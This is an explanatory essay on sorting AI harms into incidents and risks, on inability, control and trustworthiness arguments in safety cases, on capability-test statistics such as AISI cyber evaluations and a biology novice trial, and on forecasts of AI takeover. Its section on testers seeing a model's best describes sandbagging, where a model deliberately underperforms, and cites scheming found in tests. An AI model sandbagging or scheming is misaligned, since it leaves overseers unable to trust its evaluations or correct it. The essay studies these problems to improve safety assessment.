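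Some of the processes in this story have already begun, so the harm is partly present and partly future. Kasirzadeh compares it with climate change and quotes Toby Ord's remark that, in that case, "some level of catastrophe is assured" and the main uncertainty is how bad it will be.

We can split a harm by size and date and sort each part separately. Suppose criminals who imitate voices with AI stole €100 million in one country last year. The police are sure the criminals will steal at least €50 million this year, and think there is a 30% chance they will steal over €200 million. Last year's thefts are incidents. The first €50 million of this year's losses is sure to happen and needs a remedy, such as a fund for the victims. A total above €200 million is a risk, while losses greater than all the money in the country are impossible.

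The €200 million figure is partly arbitrary, and the police could have chosen €150 million. But they need some such figure because they can't call "the rise of AI fraud" as a whole certain or uncertain when only part of it is certain.

Kasirzadeh's theory also shows why assessing each harm separately may not be enough. Suppose there are five kinds of disruption, each with a 10% chance of happening in any year, and that society collapses if at least three happen in the same year. If they are independent, the probability of a collapse is

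**10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9% a year.**

Now suppose that the disruptions tend to come together. One year in five is a bad year, when each disruption has a 50% chance of happening, and in other years none happens. Each still has a 10% chance overall. But in a bad year there is a 50% chance of at least three, so the probability of a collapse is 20% of 50%, or 10% a year, nearly twelve times as high as before. An assessor who looked at each disruption alone would miss this increase, because each is as likely as before, so the collapse needs its own entry.

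Perset and Aranda similarly include a "series of events" in their definition, partly because small incidents may accumulate into a serious one.

One objection to Kasirzadeh is that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a disruption can spread around the world, but weaker evidence that the world couldn't recover, since most of those economies and supply chains did.

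Another objection is that nobody can track so many small effects. Kasirzadeh thinks the complexity is a reason to monitor more closely, as financial regulators do for dangers to the whole banking system. But she leaves open where the critical thresholds lie. A developer can put "collapse through accumulated disruptions" under risk assessment but can hardly say how large the risk is until someone can estimate those thresholds.

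### Does talk of risk make present harms look hypothetical?

Many critics object to the attention that AI takeovers receive. As Zanotti and colleagues summarize the complaint, AI already involves more mundane problems, including discrimination, privacy violations, environmental damage and the exploitation of workers.

The dispute has sometimes been personal. Kasirzadeh recalls a 2023 interview with Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had left Google to speak openly about the technology's dangers. Hinton said that his concerns differed from those of Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, and that hers were not "existentially serious".

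The word "risk" can also mislead when the harm has already happened. If a report says that a hiring tool "poses a risk of discrimination" after 90 women have missed interviews because of it, readers may think the discrimination is only a future possibility. Even Zanotti and colleagues call the mundane problems "forms of risk", although people have been suffering some of them for years.

A risk is not certain, so someone who applies this condition can't call the 90 missed interviews a risk. She has to report them as a harm, with a number and a remedy. The complaint is therefore a good objection to careless use of the word "risk", but it supports the three conditions. It also doesn't show that future harms matter less. A developer can compensate people its product has hurt and still take precautions against a biological attack.

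A critic could answer that regulators and company directors mostly act on lists of risks, so a harm taken off the list may lose its budget. This is a serious practical worry, as it was with the project manager's list of issues. The remedy is to give incidents, and harms that are certain, at least as much authority and money as risks.

Kasirzadeh offers a different way to end the dispute. If small harms can accumulate into a catastrophe, people who worry about discrimination and people who worry about extinction share an interest in preventing those harms. This argument may well persuade some people who think only about extinction. But it makes the case for helping the 90 women depend on a theory about the collapse of civilization, even though they have missed their interviews whether or not that theory is true.

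## When may a danger from an AI system be ruled out?

A company that sorts the hazards of its AI system has to give a reason for every harm it rules out. The reason is often that the model lacks an ability the harm would require. For example, a chatbot that can't write working code can't write a program that shuts down a hospital's computers.

### The argument from inability

If a model lacks an ability that a harm requires, it can't cause that harm. By the third condition, the harm is not a risk of using the model, although people may still cause it by other means.

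Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, use the term *inability argument* for an argument that a model is incapable of a harm "even absent any safeguards". In a *control argument*, the model has the ability but safeguards stop it from doing harm. In a *trustworthiness argument*, it may have the ability but reliably behaves well. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to break into a network may still be able to explain it, and a user may find a wording that gets round the refusal. Testers who want to show inability therefore can't count a refusal as a failure to do the task.

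*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a very strong version of the claim, in which the system can't cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". Nobody can test every modification and use, so a developer has to infer the claim from a limited number of tests.

Goemans and colleagues show how this inference might work for cyberattacks. The developer first describes an attacker, a method and a target. For example, someone without technical training might use the model to find and exploit weaknesses in a country's critical infrastructure. Since nobody can safely test this on a real power station, the developer chooses *proxy tasks*, which any model capable of the real attack should also be able to do. A model that fails them is presumably incapable of the attack. In a *capture-the-flag* exercise, for instance, the model must break into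 a practice system and find a hidden string of characters. The developer sets a score that would show that the model could raise an untrained person to the level of a beginner in cybersecurity. If the model scores lower, the developer concludes that this danger is absent.

Testing can rule out a danger only if the test covers the relevant ability, the testers have drawn out the model's best performance, and deployment adds nothing to what the model can do. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an inability argument, which holds that a system is safe because it lacks the abilities needed to cause harm. The paper offers this as an illustration and does not claim that such an argument would be sound even for near-term systems.

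### Does the test cover the ability?

Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test at least the easiest ways of doing harm, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This rule would work well for people, but the abilities of AI models are less even. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, points out in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily completes others that people find hard. A model that fails at the attack people consider easiest might therefore still manage a harder one.

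A model can also fail a test for reasons other than lacking the ability being tested. In April 2026, AISI tried Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on the kind of computers that control industrial equipment. The model failed, but according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it got stuck in the part of the exercise that involved ordinary computers, so the test showed little about whether it could attack industrial ones. A newer version of the same model later completed the whole exercise in 3 of 10 attempts.

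Developers can test only for dangers that somebody has thought of. Goemans and colleagues accept that a developer can't test for kinds of cyberattack that don't exist yet, so they propose that it watch for them after release and have a plan for taking the model offline. They admit that the harm may come faster than anyone can respond.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) suggests a way to find harms that nobody has yet imagined. One team would write detailed stories of possible catastrophes, and insurance underwriters would then estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The American government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, each company estimates what it would have to pay if a bomb spread radioactive material from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a particular Tuesday. Stories this specific can also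 calm people, because the detail may reveal that a catastrophe would require a series of unlikely steps. But the team could not be sure it had thought of every possible harm, however many stories it wrote.

Feakins and colleagues object more generally to calling a system safe because its developer tested it and found nothing wrong. They write that aeroplanes are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, and that test flights are only one part of the evidence. The comparison is fair, though engineers understand the parts of an aeroplane far better than developers understand the parts of a model. Developers can still do more than test the finished model. If they remove material about dangerous viruses from the training data, they have a reason besides the test results to expect that the model can't help someone work with those viruses, although Feakins and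 colleagues doubt that anyone can remove all such material.

### Have the testers seen the model's best?

A model's score depends on how hard the testers try. They can improve the instructions, give the model tools such as a web browser, train it further on examples of the task, or let it work for longer. If they skip these steps, the model may be able to do more than its score suggests.

AISI's results show how much a token limit can matter. In its standard set of cyber tasks, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) so that it can compare models over time. Under this limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and without it, the model solved the sixth on every attempt too. In the simulated attacks, where AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached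 the limit. A model that fails under one limit may succeed under a higher one, and some attackers have a lot of money to spend on tokens.

The model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. One check is to train it on examples of the task done well, which would probably bring out a hidden ability, though the check can fail if the examples are poor. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the models of the time could deceive in this way. That is less reassuring for later models, because OpenAI and Apollo Research have found scheming in tests.

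Because testers may miss part of a model's ability, Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds. If a score of 60% would mean real danger, the developer might act at 40%, so that the model would stay below 60% even if users moderately improved its performance.

### What deployment adds

An inability argument also has to hold after release. *Safety Cases* (2024) makes it an explicit premise that the model will remain unable to do the proxy tasks even as it learns or people modify it. Ziosi and colleagues note that a frontier system's abilities depend partly on its tools. A customer who connects a model to a database of known security flaws may therefore give it an ability it didn't have in the developer's test.

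A developer that runs the model on its own computers can watch for new tools and training methods that make a ruled-out danger possible, and withdraw the model if necessary. A developer that publishes the model for anyone to download can't take it back, so when it rules out a danger, it has to allow for every tool and training method that people invent later.

### What failed attempts prove

Suppose a model has the same unknown probability p of succeeding each time it tries a task, and the attempts are independent. The probability that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with n failures, we can ask what value of p would make such a run of failures only 5% likely:

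**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).**

This is the 95% upper bound on the success rate.

| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Ten failed attempts at a task rule out very little. A model that can never do the task would fail all ten, but a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would also fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time.

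By the same formula, an attacker with a 1% success rate has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. So 300 failures in a test can't exclude a danger from people who can also make 300 attempts. Testers would need about three million failures to lower the upper bound on the success rate to one in a million.

The "95%" describes how often the method gives a correct bound. It isn't the probability that the success rate is below the bound calculated from this test. That probability also depends on what we believed before the test. Suppose the testers think there is a 50% probability that the model can't do the task at all, and a 50% probability that it succeeds in a fifth of its attempts. A model of the second kind would fail ten times in a row with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. By Bayes' theorem, ten failures lower the probability that the model has the ability from 50% to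 about 10%. More failures would lower it further but never to zero.

The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent and that the test is a good one. If the testers use the same badly worded instructions 300 times, they have learned little more than they would from using them once. Suppose there is a 10% chance that their instructions are bad, and that the model would succeed 30% of the time with good ones. Even if its success rate is only 1% in the other 90% of cases, its average success rate for someone with good instructions is

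**0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%.**

Ten times as many failures might reduce the 1% to 0.1%, but the average would still be about 3.1%. Most of the remaining danger comes from the chance that the test is wrong, as with a flawed safety argument. The testers would therefore learn more by asking a different team to write new instructions.

### A trial with 153 novices

Most tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon consist of written questions. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) instead observed 153 people with little or no laboratory experience working in a laboratory. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their tasks together modeled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. 77 of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the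 best language models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had only the internet.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

The trial can't show that the models gave no help, because so few people finished that a few more successes in either group would have changed the result. Before the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish. At the success rates they actually saw, they calculate that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if the models had doubled the odds of finishing.

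Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. About 68.8% of the model group succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Combining the evidence from all the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may have made success less likely or more than twice as likely, but the best guess is a modest benefit. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

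An effect too small for a trial of this size to detect can still matter. In the previous section's example, ten people a year each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying out an attack that kills 100,000 people. If a model made each of them 1.4 times as likely to succeed, it would add about 40 expected deaths a year. But the trial doesn't show that the ratio for a laboratory task applies to a whole attack, which would also require materials, equipment and much else that the researchers left out or supplied.

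The trial is better evidence against very large effects. If these models had made novices ten times as likely to succeed, the researchers would almost certainly have noticed. Participants also had trouble getting good help from the models, which often gave wrong genetic sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

But these results apply to novices with four hours of training in using language models, and to models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using them to estimate the worst case. In an earlier exercise by the research organization RAND, teams playing terrorists planned a biological attack, and a language model made little difference to their plans. Carpenter and colleagues have similar doubts about that result, because the same teams might have found a deadlier plan later, or another way to use the model.

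### How exclusions expire

AISI's other simulated attack, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps in about ten attempts and never finished. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and finished in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer version finished in 6 of 10.

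The difference between zero and three successes is weak evidence when each model has only ten attempts. If the two models were equally good and three of their twenty attempts succeeded, Mythos Preview would get all three about one time in ten by luck alone. The average number of steps completed is better evidence that Mythos Preview was the stronger model. Counting only complete successes is also a poor way to rule out a danger, because a model that gets halfway is much closer to success than one that fails at the first step.

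A small improvement in how reliably a model completes each step can greatly raise its chance of finishing a long task. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of completing each of 32 steps, independently, and must stop if it fails one. Its chance of finishing is 0.9³², or about 3%, so it would probably fail all of ten attempts. If a new version has a 96% chance of completing each step, its chance of finishing is about 27%. Testers who recorded only complete successes might see none from the old version, so the ability could seem to appear suddenly in the new one.

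AISI also estimates the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it estimated that the length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Suppose a harm requires tasks eight times as long as today's models can manage. Models would need three doublings to reach that length, which would take two years at the slower rate but about 14 months at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend predicted.

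Anyone who rules out a danger because a model is unable to cause it should state which version was tested, what tools and budget it had, and when it will be tested again. The version matters because AISI found large differences between two versions of Mythos Preview that had the same name.

The simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview's success there showed that poorly defended networks were in danger, but AISI can't say whether the model could attack a well-defended company.

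### "Cannot rule out"

OpenAI calls its highest capability threshold for cyberattacks Critical, and requires stronger safeguards at that level. A model reaches this threshold if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

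On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. OpenAI tightened its security and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said the company now believed the model had reached Critical. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) repeated this conclusion on 3 September, when the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

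The wording changed because a few clear successes can show that a model has an ability, but no number of failures can completely rule the ability out.

In August even the hazard was uncertain, because OpenAI didn't know whether Astra had the ability. By September the hazard was established, but the harm was still neither certain nor impossible, since it depended on whether somebody got around the safeguards or the model acted without permission. OpenAI could no longer use an inability argument and had to rely on control and trustworthiness. It reported, for example, that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in a test of attempts to trick it, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes misuse harder but not impossible, so OpenAI added monitoring and limited who could use the most advanced cyber abilities.

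Anthropic has also ruled out dangers by comparing a new model with one it has already assessed. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having reached any threshold it treated earlier models as having reached, and concludes that Opus 5 has not reached a threshold if Mythos, which is stronger but roughly similar, did not.

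The comparison saves work, but any mistake about the first model carries over to the second. Small differences can also add up. If each of ten successive models is 5% more capable than the one before, and the developer calls every pair "similar", the last is 63% more capable than the original. Mowshowitz adds that Opus 5 is half the price and somewhat faster, and that someone should check whether this matters. The lower price could matter because an attacker with a fixed budget gets twice as many attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, going from 100 attempts to 200 raises the chance of at least one success from 63% to 87%.

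He also complains that Anthropic's tests of autonomy are *saturated*, meaning that models now score so highly that the tests can't distinguish between them. A saturated test can't show that a model lacks an ability, so the company has to rely more on judgement.

### If almost nothing can be ruled out

OpenAI's policy in August was to treat an ability as present when the company couldn't rule it out. One objection is that almost nothing can be ruled out. If no number of failed attempts proves that a model lacks an ability, a developer who followed this policy strictly would have to treat every model as dangerous, including one that only sorts photographs.

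The objection succeeds if "rule out" means "prove impossible". But a developer can use a weaker standard, as nuclear regulators do when they call an accident practically eliminated. Suppose safeguards would cost €20 million, and releasing a model without them would cause an expected loss of €10 billion if it had the dangerous ability. The safeguards are then worth paying for, assuming they would prevent the loss, whenever the probability of the ability is above

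**€20 million / €10 billion = 0.2%.**

The developer can count the ability as ruled out once its probability is below 0.2%. Suppose the probability starts at 20%, and each of several independent tests would detect the ability nine times out of ten if the model had it. One negative test lowers the probability to about 2.4%, a second to about 0.25%, and a third to about 0.025%. After the third test, the developer can reasonably release the model without the safeguards, even though the ability remains possible. For the photograph sorter, the probability would be far below the limit before anyone ran a test.

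OpenAI also based its announcement on more than a mere possibility. Astra had performed very well in early tests, and experts had assessed it. For 25 days, the company treated Astra as having the ability, which gave it time to gather better evidence. The ability turned out to be there. One correct warning doesn't show that the policy is right in general, but it does show the advantage of acting before the evidence is complete.

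Precaution can also cause problems for people outside the company. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people who defend computer systems. If the model had lacked the ability, any such disruption would have been unnecessary.

Calculating a cut-off stops being useful when the possible loss has no limit. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity would appear infinite. The cut-off would then be zero, so no test could justify a release. They recommend a principle from British safety regulation, under which people must make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable". A company has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Someone must judge what is grossly disproportionate, though the harm need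 not be proved impossible. A developer that makes this judgement alone weighs its own costs against harm that would mostly fall on other people.

The thresholds are also vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and many policies included words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no way to measure them. OpenAI's threshold refers to "many" well-protected systems, and two careful testers could disagree about whether five is many. If a developer doesn't say beforehand which results would rule an ability out, outsiders can't check whether it applied the same standard to a model it was eager to release.

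## What if an AI catastrophe is held to be certain, or impossible?

Some people think AI will kill everyone, and others think this can't happen. If either were strictly right, an AI catastrophe wouldn't be a risk under the three conditions, because it would be certain or impossible. But the actual claims of both camps are usually weaker than their slogans.

### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

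Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, titled their 2025 book about *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than any human, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* summarizes their reasons. They argue that AI won't stop improving when it reaches the human level, and that the goals developers specify in training will stop mattering once a system can rewrite itself. They also argue that engineers can't inspect a system's plans, because developers grow neural networks instead of designing them.

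The title begins with "if", and other members of the institute also make the prediction conditional. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI said that superintelligence would go "catastrophically wrong" if humanity built it with current methods and understanding.

Let B be the statement that somebody builds superintelligence with present methods, and let C be the catastrophe. The claim is then that P(C | B) = 1. Suppose, to invent a figure, that the probability of B is 0.3. The probability of a catastrophe by this route is

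**P(B and C) = P(B) × P(C | B) = 0.3 × 1 = 0.3.**

This probability is above 0 and below 1, so the catastrophe is a risk, and people's decisions can change how likely it is. If a treaty lowered the probability of B to 0.1, the probability of a catastrophe by this route would also fall to 0.1.

The words "with present methods" matter too. Suppose the probability that somebody builds superintelligence by any method is 0.3, and there is a one in three chance that the builders will by then have found and used a safe method. The probability of B is then 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2. So even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, people can reduce the risk either by not building superintelligence or by learning to build it differently.

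Allowing for doubt about the argument changes the result only slightly, even if no argument about an unprecedented technology deserves a probability of 1. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it is. Then P(C | B), the probability of catastrophe if superintelligence is built, is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, and the probability of catastrophe by this route is about 0.28 instead of 0.3. A government deciding whether to let anyone build superintelligence would hardly care about that difference, and should care much more about whether the claim is conditional.

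Other alarmed researchers describe catastrophe as conditional or probable to some degree, not certain. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do. She expects AI systems to be able to overpower humanity very easily "if we go through this feedback loop", in which AI speeds up AI research. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. According to Mother Jones, even the AI safety community mostly expects such dangers to be years away and doesn't regard them as inevitable.

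### "Certain unless we act"

If a catastrophe is certain unless we act, we have about the strongest reason to act that we could have, but if it is certain whatever we do, we have no reason to try to prevent it. The man in the aeroplane without a parachute is in the first position until he jumps, because he can still decide to stay in the plane.

People often repeat a forecast without its condition. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) collects several forecasts from AI researchers. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50% but gave no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. We can't tell from these figures how far the three disagree. Williams's overall estimate might be low if he expected governments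 to intervene.

An unconditional forecast can also mislead the people whose decision it depends on. Suppose a forecaster thinks the probability of catastrophe is 70% without regulation and 10% with it, and is 90% sure that the government will regulate. Her overall forecast is

**0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 70% = 16%.**

If ministers decide that 16% is too low to justify regulation, the probability rises to 70%. A reader commenting under Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* similarly says that some optimistic forecasts probably assume governments will ban or restrict the technology. Ministers therefore need separate probabilities for what happens with and without regulation, because the overall figure includes a guess about what they will do.

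### The doomed climber

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) draw a strange conclusion from the assumption that AI is sure to fail. They imagine watching a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. We should refuse, because a fall from four feet will only break a few bones, and a fall from higher up would be worse.

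The argument about AI has the same form. Suppose we are sure that AI will eventually fail, that a more powerful AI will fail worse, and that a safety measure will delay the failure until the AI is more powerful. Then we shouldn't take the measure. Cappelen and colleagues use "failure" to mean an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths, far short of extinction.

They then restate the argument with weaker assumptions. There may be pillows or spikes under the cliff, so a higher fall isn't sure to be worse, and the chalk may not help. It is enough that we expect chalk to lead to a higher fall, and a higher fall to do more damage. But they still assume there will be a fall.

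Invented figures can show what happens if we drop that assumption too. Without a safety measure, an AI system is sure to fail early and kill 10,000 people. With the measure, it has a probability p of failing later and killing a million people, and otherwise it never fails. Expected deaths with the measure are 1,000,000 × p, so the measure is worth taking only if p is below 1%. If p is 50%, the measure adds 490,000 expected deaths.

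The argument against safety measures can work even if failure is uncertain, but it then depends on figures that nobody knows. For example, if the later failure would kill 15,000 people instead of a million, the measure would be worth taking whenever p, the probability of that failure, was below two-thirds. If failure is certain, p is 1, and any measure that makes the failure worse is a mistake.

Small yearly chances of failure can add up to near certainty over time, but not if they shrink fast enough. If the chance is 10% this year and halves every year after that, the chance that AI ever fails is about 19%.

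Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve this fast, because it depends on fallible people, such as programmers, regulators and whoever would have to cut the power. They add that safety gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, just as the centre of a dartboard is harder to hit than the board, while causing damage requires no such precision. These are good reasons to doubt that the yearly chance will keep halving, but they rest on analogies and don't show that the chance of failure is 1.

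They also call complete certainty about the end of humanity implausible, because a superintelligent system might ignore people as people mostly ignore ants.

Even if we were certain of a final catastrophe, we could still have reason to prevent smaller ones. In another of their examples, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving it means that the first attack kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but of course we should still save it. They add that the case of AI is less simple, since preventing small accidents could attract more investment and bring the final catastrophe sooner.

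### Never, not with present methods, or not soon

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is among the best-known sceptics. TVW reports that he considers the risks of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown, and quotes him as calling capture and centralized control of AI the "biggest danger". Neither statement implies that a takeover is impossible, only that the risk is smaller than people say and that another danger is bigger.

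Researchers' main concerns are a poor guide to how likely they think a catastrophe is. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on surveys about AI, mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. A researcher in the other 97% could still think a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening.

A sceptic who says "AI won't take over" might mean that it never could. The sceptic is then claiming that the probability is zero, and needs an argument as strong as the ones physicists gave that a nuclear explosion could not ignite the atmosphere.

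The sceptic might instead mean that present methods can't produce an AI capable of causing a catastrophe. Future methods still might. If there is a 40% chance that somebody discovers the missing methods by 2060, and a 5% chance of catastrophe by then if they do, the probability of catastrophe by 2060 is 2%.

Few researchers seem to think human-level AI is impossible. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which it defined as AI that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, only four (3.9%) said AGI couldn't be achieved, while 52.4% said it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The poll was small, and someone could think AGI is possible but a takeover is impossible. Still, only 7.8% said it was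 not at all plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

Researchers who think present methods will fail may agree with Yudkowsky and Soares more than either side expects. If nobody can build superintelligence with present methods, the probability of B is zero, and nobody will die that way even if the book's conditional claim is true. The two sides would then disagree about whether present methods can produce superintelligence, and perhaps about what other methods would lead to.

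The sceptic may also mean only that a takeover won't happen soon. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come close to this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where they argue that people adopt AI slowly in safety-critical areas. AI Futures Project's critique, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, attributes to them the stronger view that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible".

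The two sides later wrote a joint statement, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues' *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They agree that AI will mostly be a normal tool until strong AGI emerges, if it ever does, and that through at least 2029 it will stay unsuitable for uses that demand very high reliability. This is a claim about timing, and it is weak evidence of what Narayanan and Kapoor believe about the longer term, because their opponents had to agree to it too.

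If the word "superintelligence" is meaningless, we can't give any claim that uses it a probability, not even zero. But a critic who thinks the word is meaningless can still estimate how likely AI is to kill a tenth of humanity, because that question doesn't use it.

New evidence can quickly weaken a claim of "not soon". On 5 November 2026, METR reported that AI development at Anthropic, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. But according to Mother Jones, Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't judge how convincing the finding is.

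### What surveys have found

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. Its general question is how likely advances in AI are to wipe out humanity or leave it disempowered in a "similarly permanent and severe" way.

AI Impacts sent its latest survey to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. Respondents answered in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. Portfolio reports 2,052 responses, a rate of about 10%. Excluding people invited by mistake left 1,580. On the general question, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at those venues.

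For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute instead asked a panel of experts in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period. The experts answered separately for slow progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, and for rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans.

| Survey | Who answered | Event | Median |
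|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment, with no date | 5% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | AI researchers | The same | 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, slow progress | AI experts | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress | AI experts | The same | 10% |

The two medians of 10% measure different things. The institute's figure assumes rapid progress, has a deadline and counts only deaths. Under slow progress, its experts gave 0.08% by 2030, which someone could reasonably round to zero, but 1% by 2050. The probability also depends on the size of the event. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050.

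People often change a survey question when they report its results. Scher told TVW that the median researcher sees about a 10% chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it". But the question researchers answered also covers disempowerment, which people could survive, and doesn't include the condition that we keep building AI.

Answers also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event an adapted version of the question. Their median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range. The audience had chosen to attend, and the organizers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question, which may have led people to assume that nobody would intervene.

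### What an answer of 0% or 100% can mean

The 2023 answers ranged from 0% to 100%. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. So at most 5% of the respondents, or about 66 people, answered 100%. If the lower bound of 0% isn't rounded, at least 5% answered exactly zero.

Someone who answers 100% may believe that nothing can prevent the catastrophe. But the question has no deadline, so she may mean that it will happen eventually, perhaps in a thousand years. Or she may be assuming that nobody intervenes. If she campaigns for a ban because she thinks it might work, her unconditional probability must be below 100%.

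An answer of 0% may mean that a catastrophe is impossible, or it may be 0.1% rounded down. With eight billion people alive, a 0.1% chance of extinction is eight million expected deaths, so the rounding matters. By Cromwell's rule, someone who really means zero could never change her mind, whatever AI systems went on to do. Most people who answer zero would probably change their minds given strong enough evidence, which suggests that they don't mean it literally.

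People can also put the probability of an AI catastrophe at zero because they haven't imagined how one could happen. Carpenter and colleagues warn against the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future dangers only from past ones. They argue that probabilities lose much of their meaning when nobody can list the events that might occur. A researcher who considers and rejects five ways AI could destroy humanity has reason to give those five a very low probability, but less reason to give zero to the ones she hasn't thought of.

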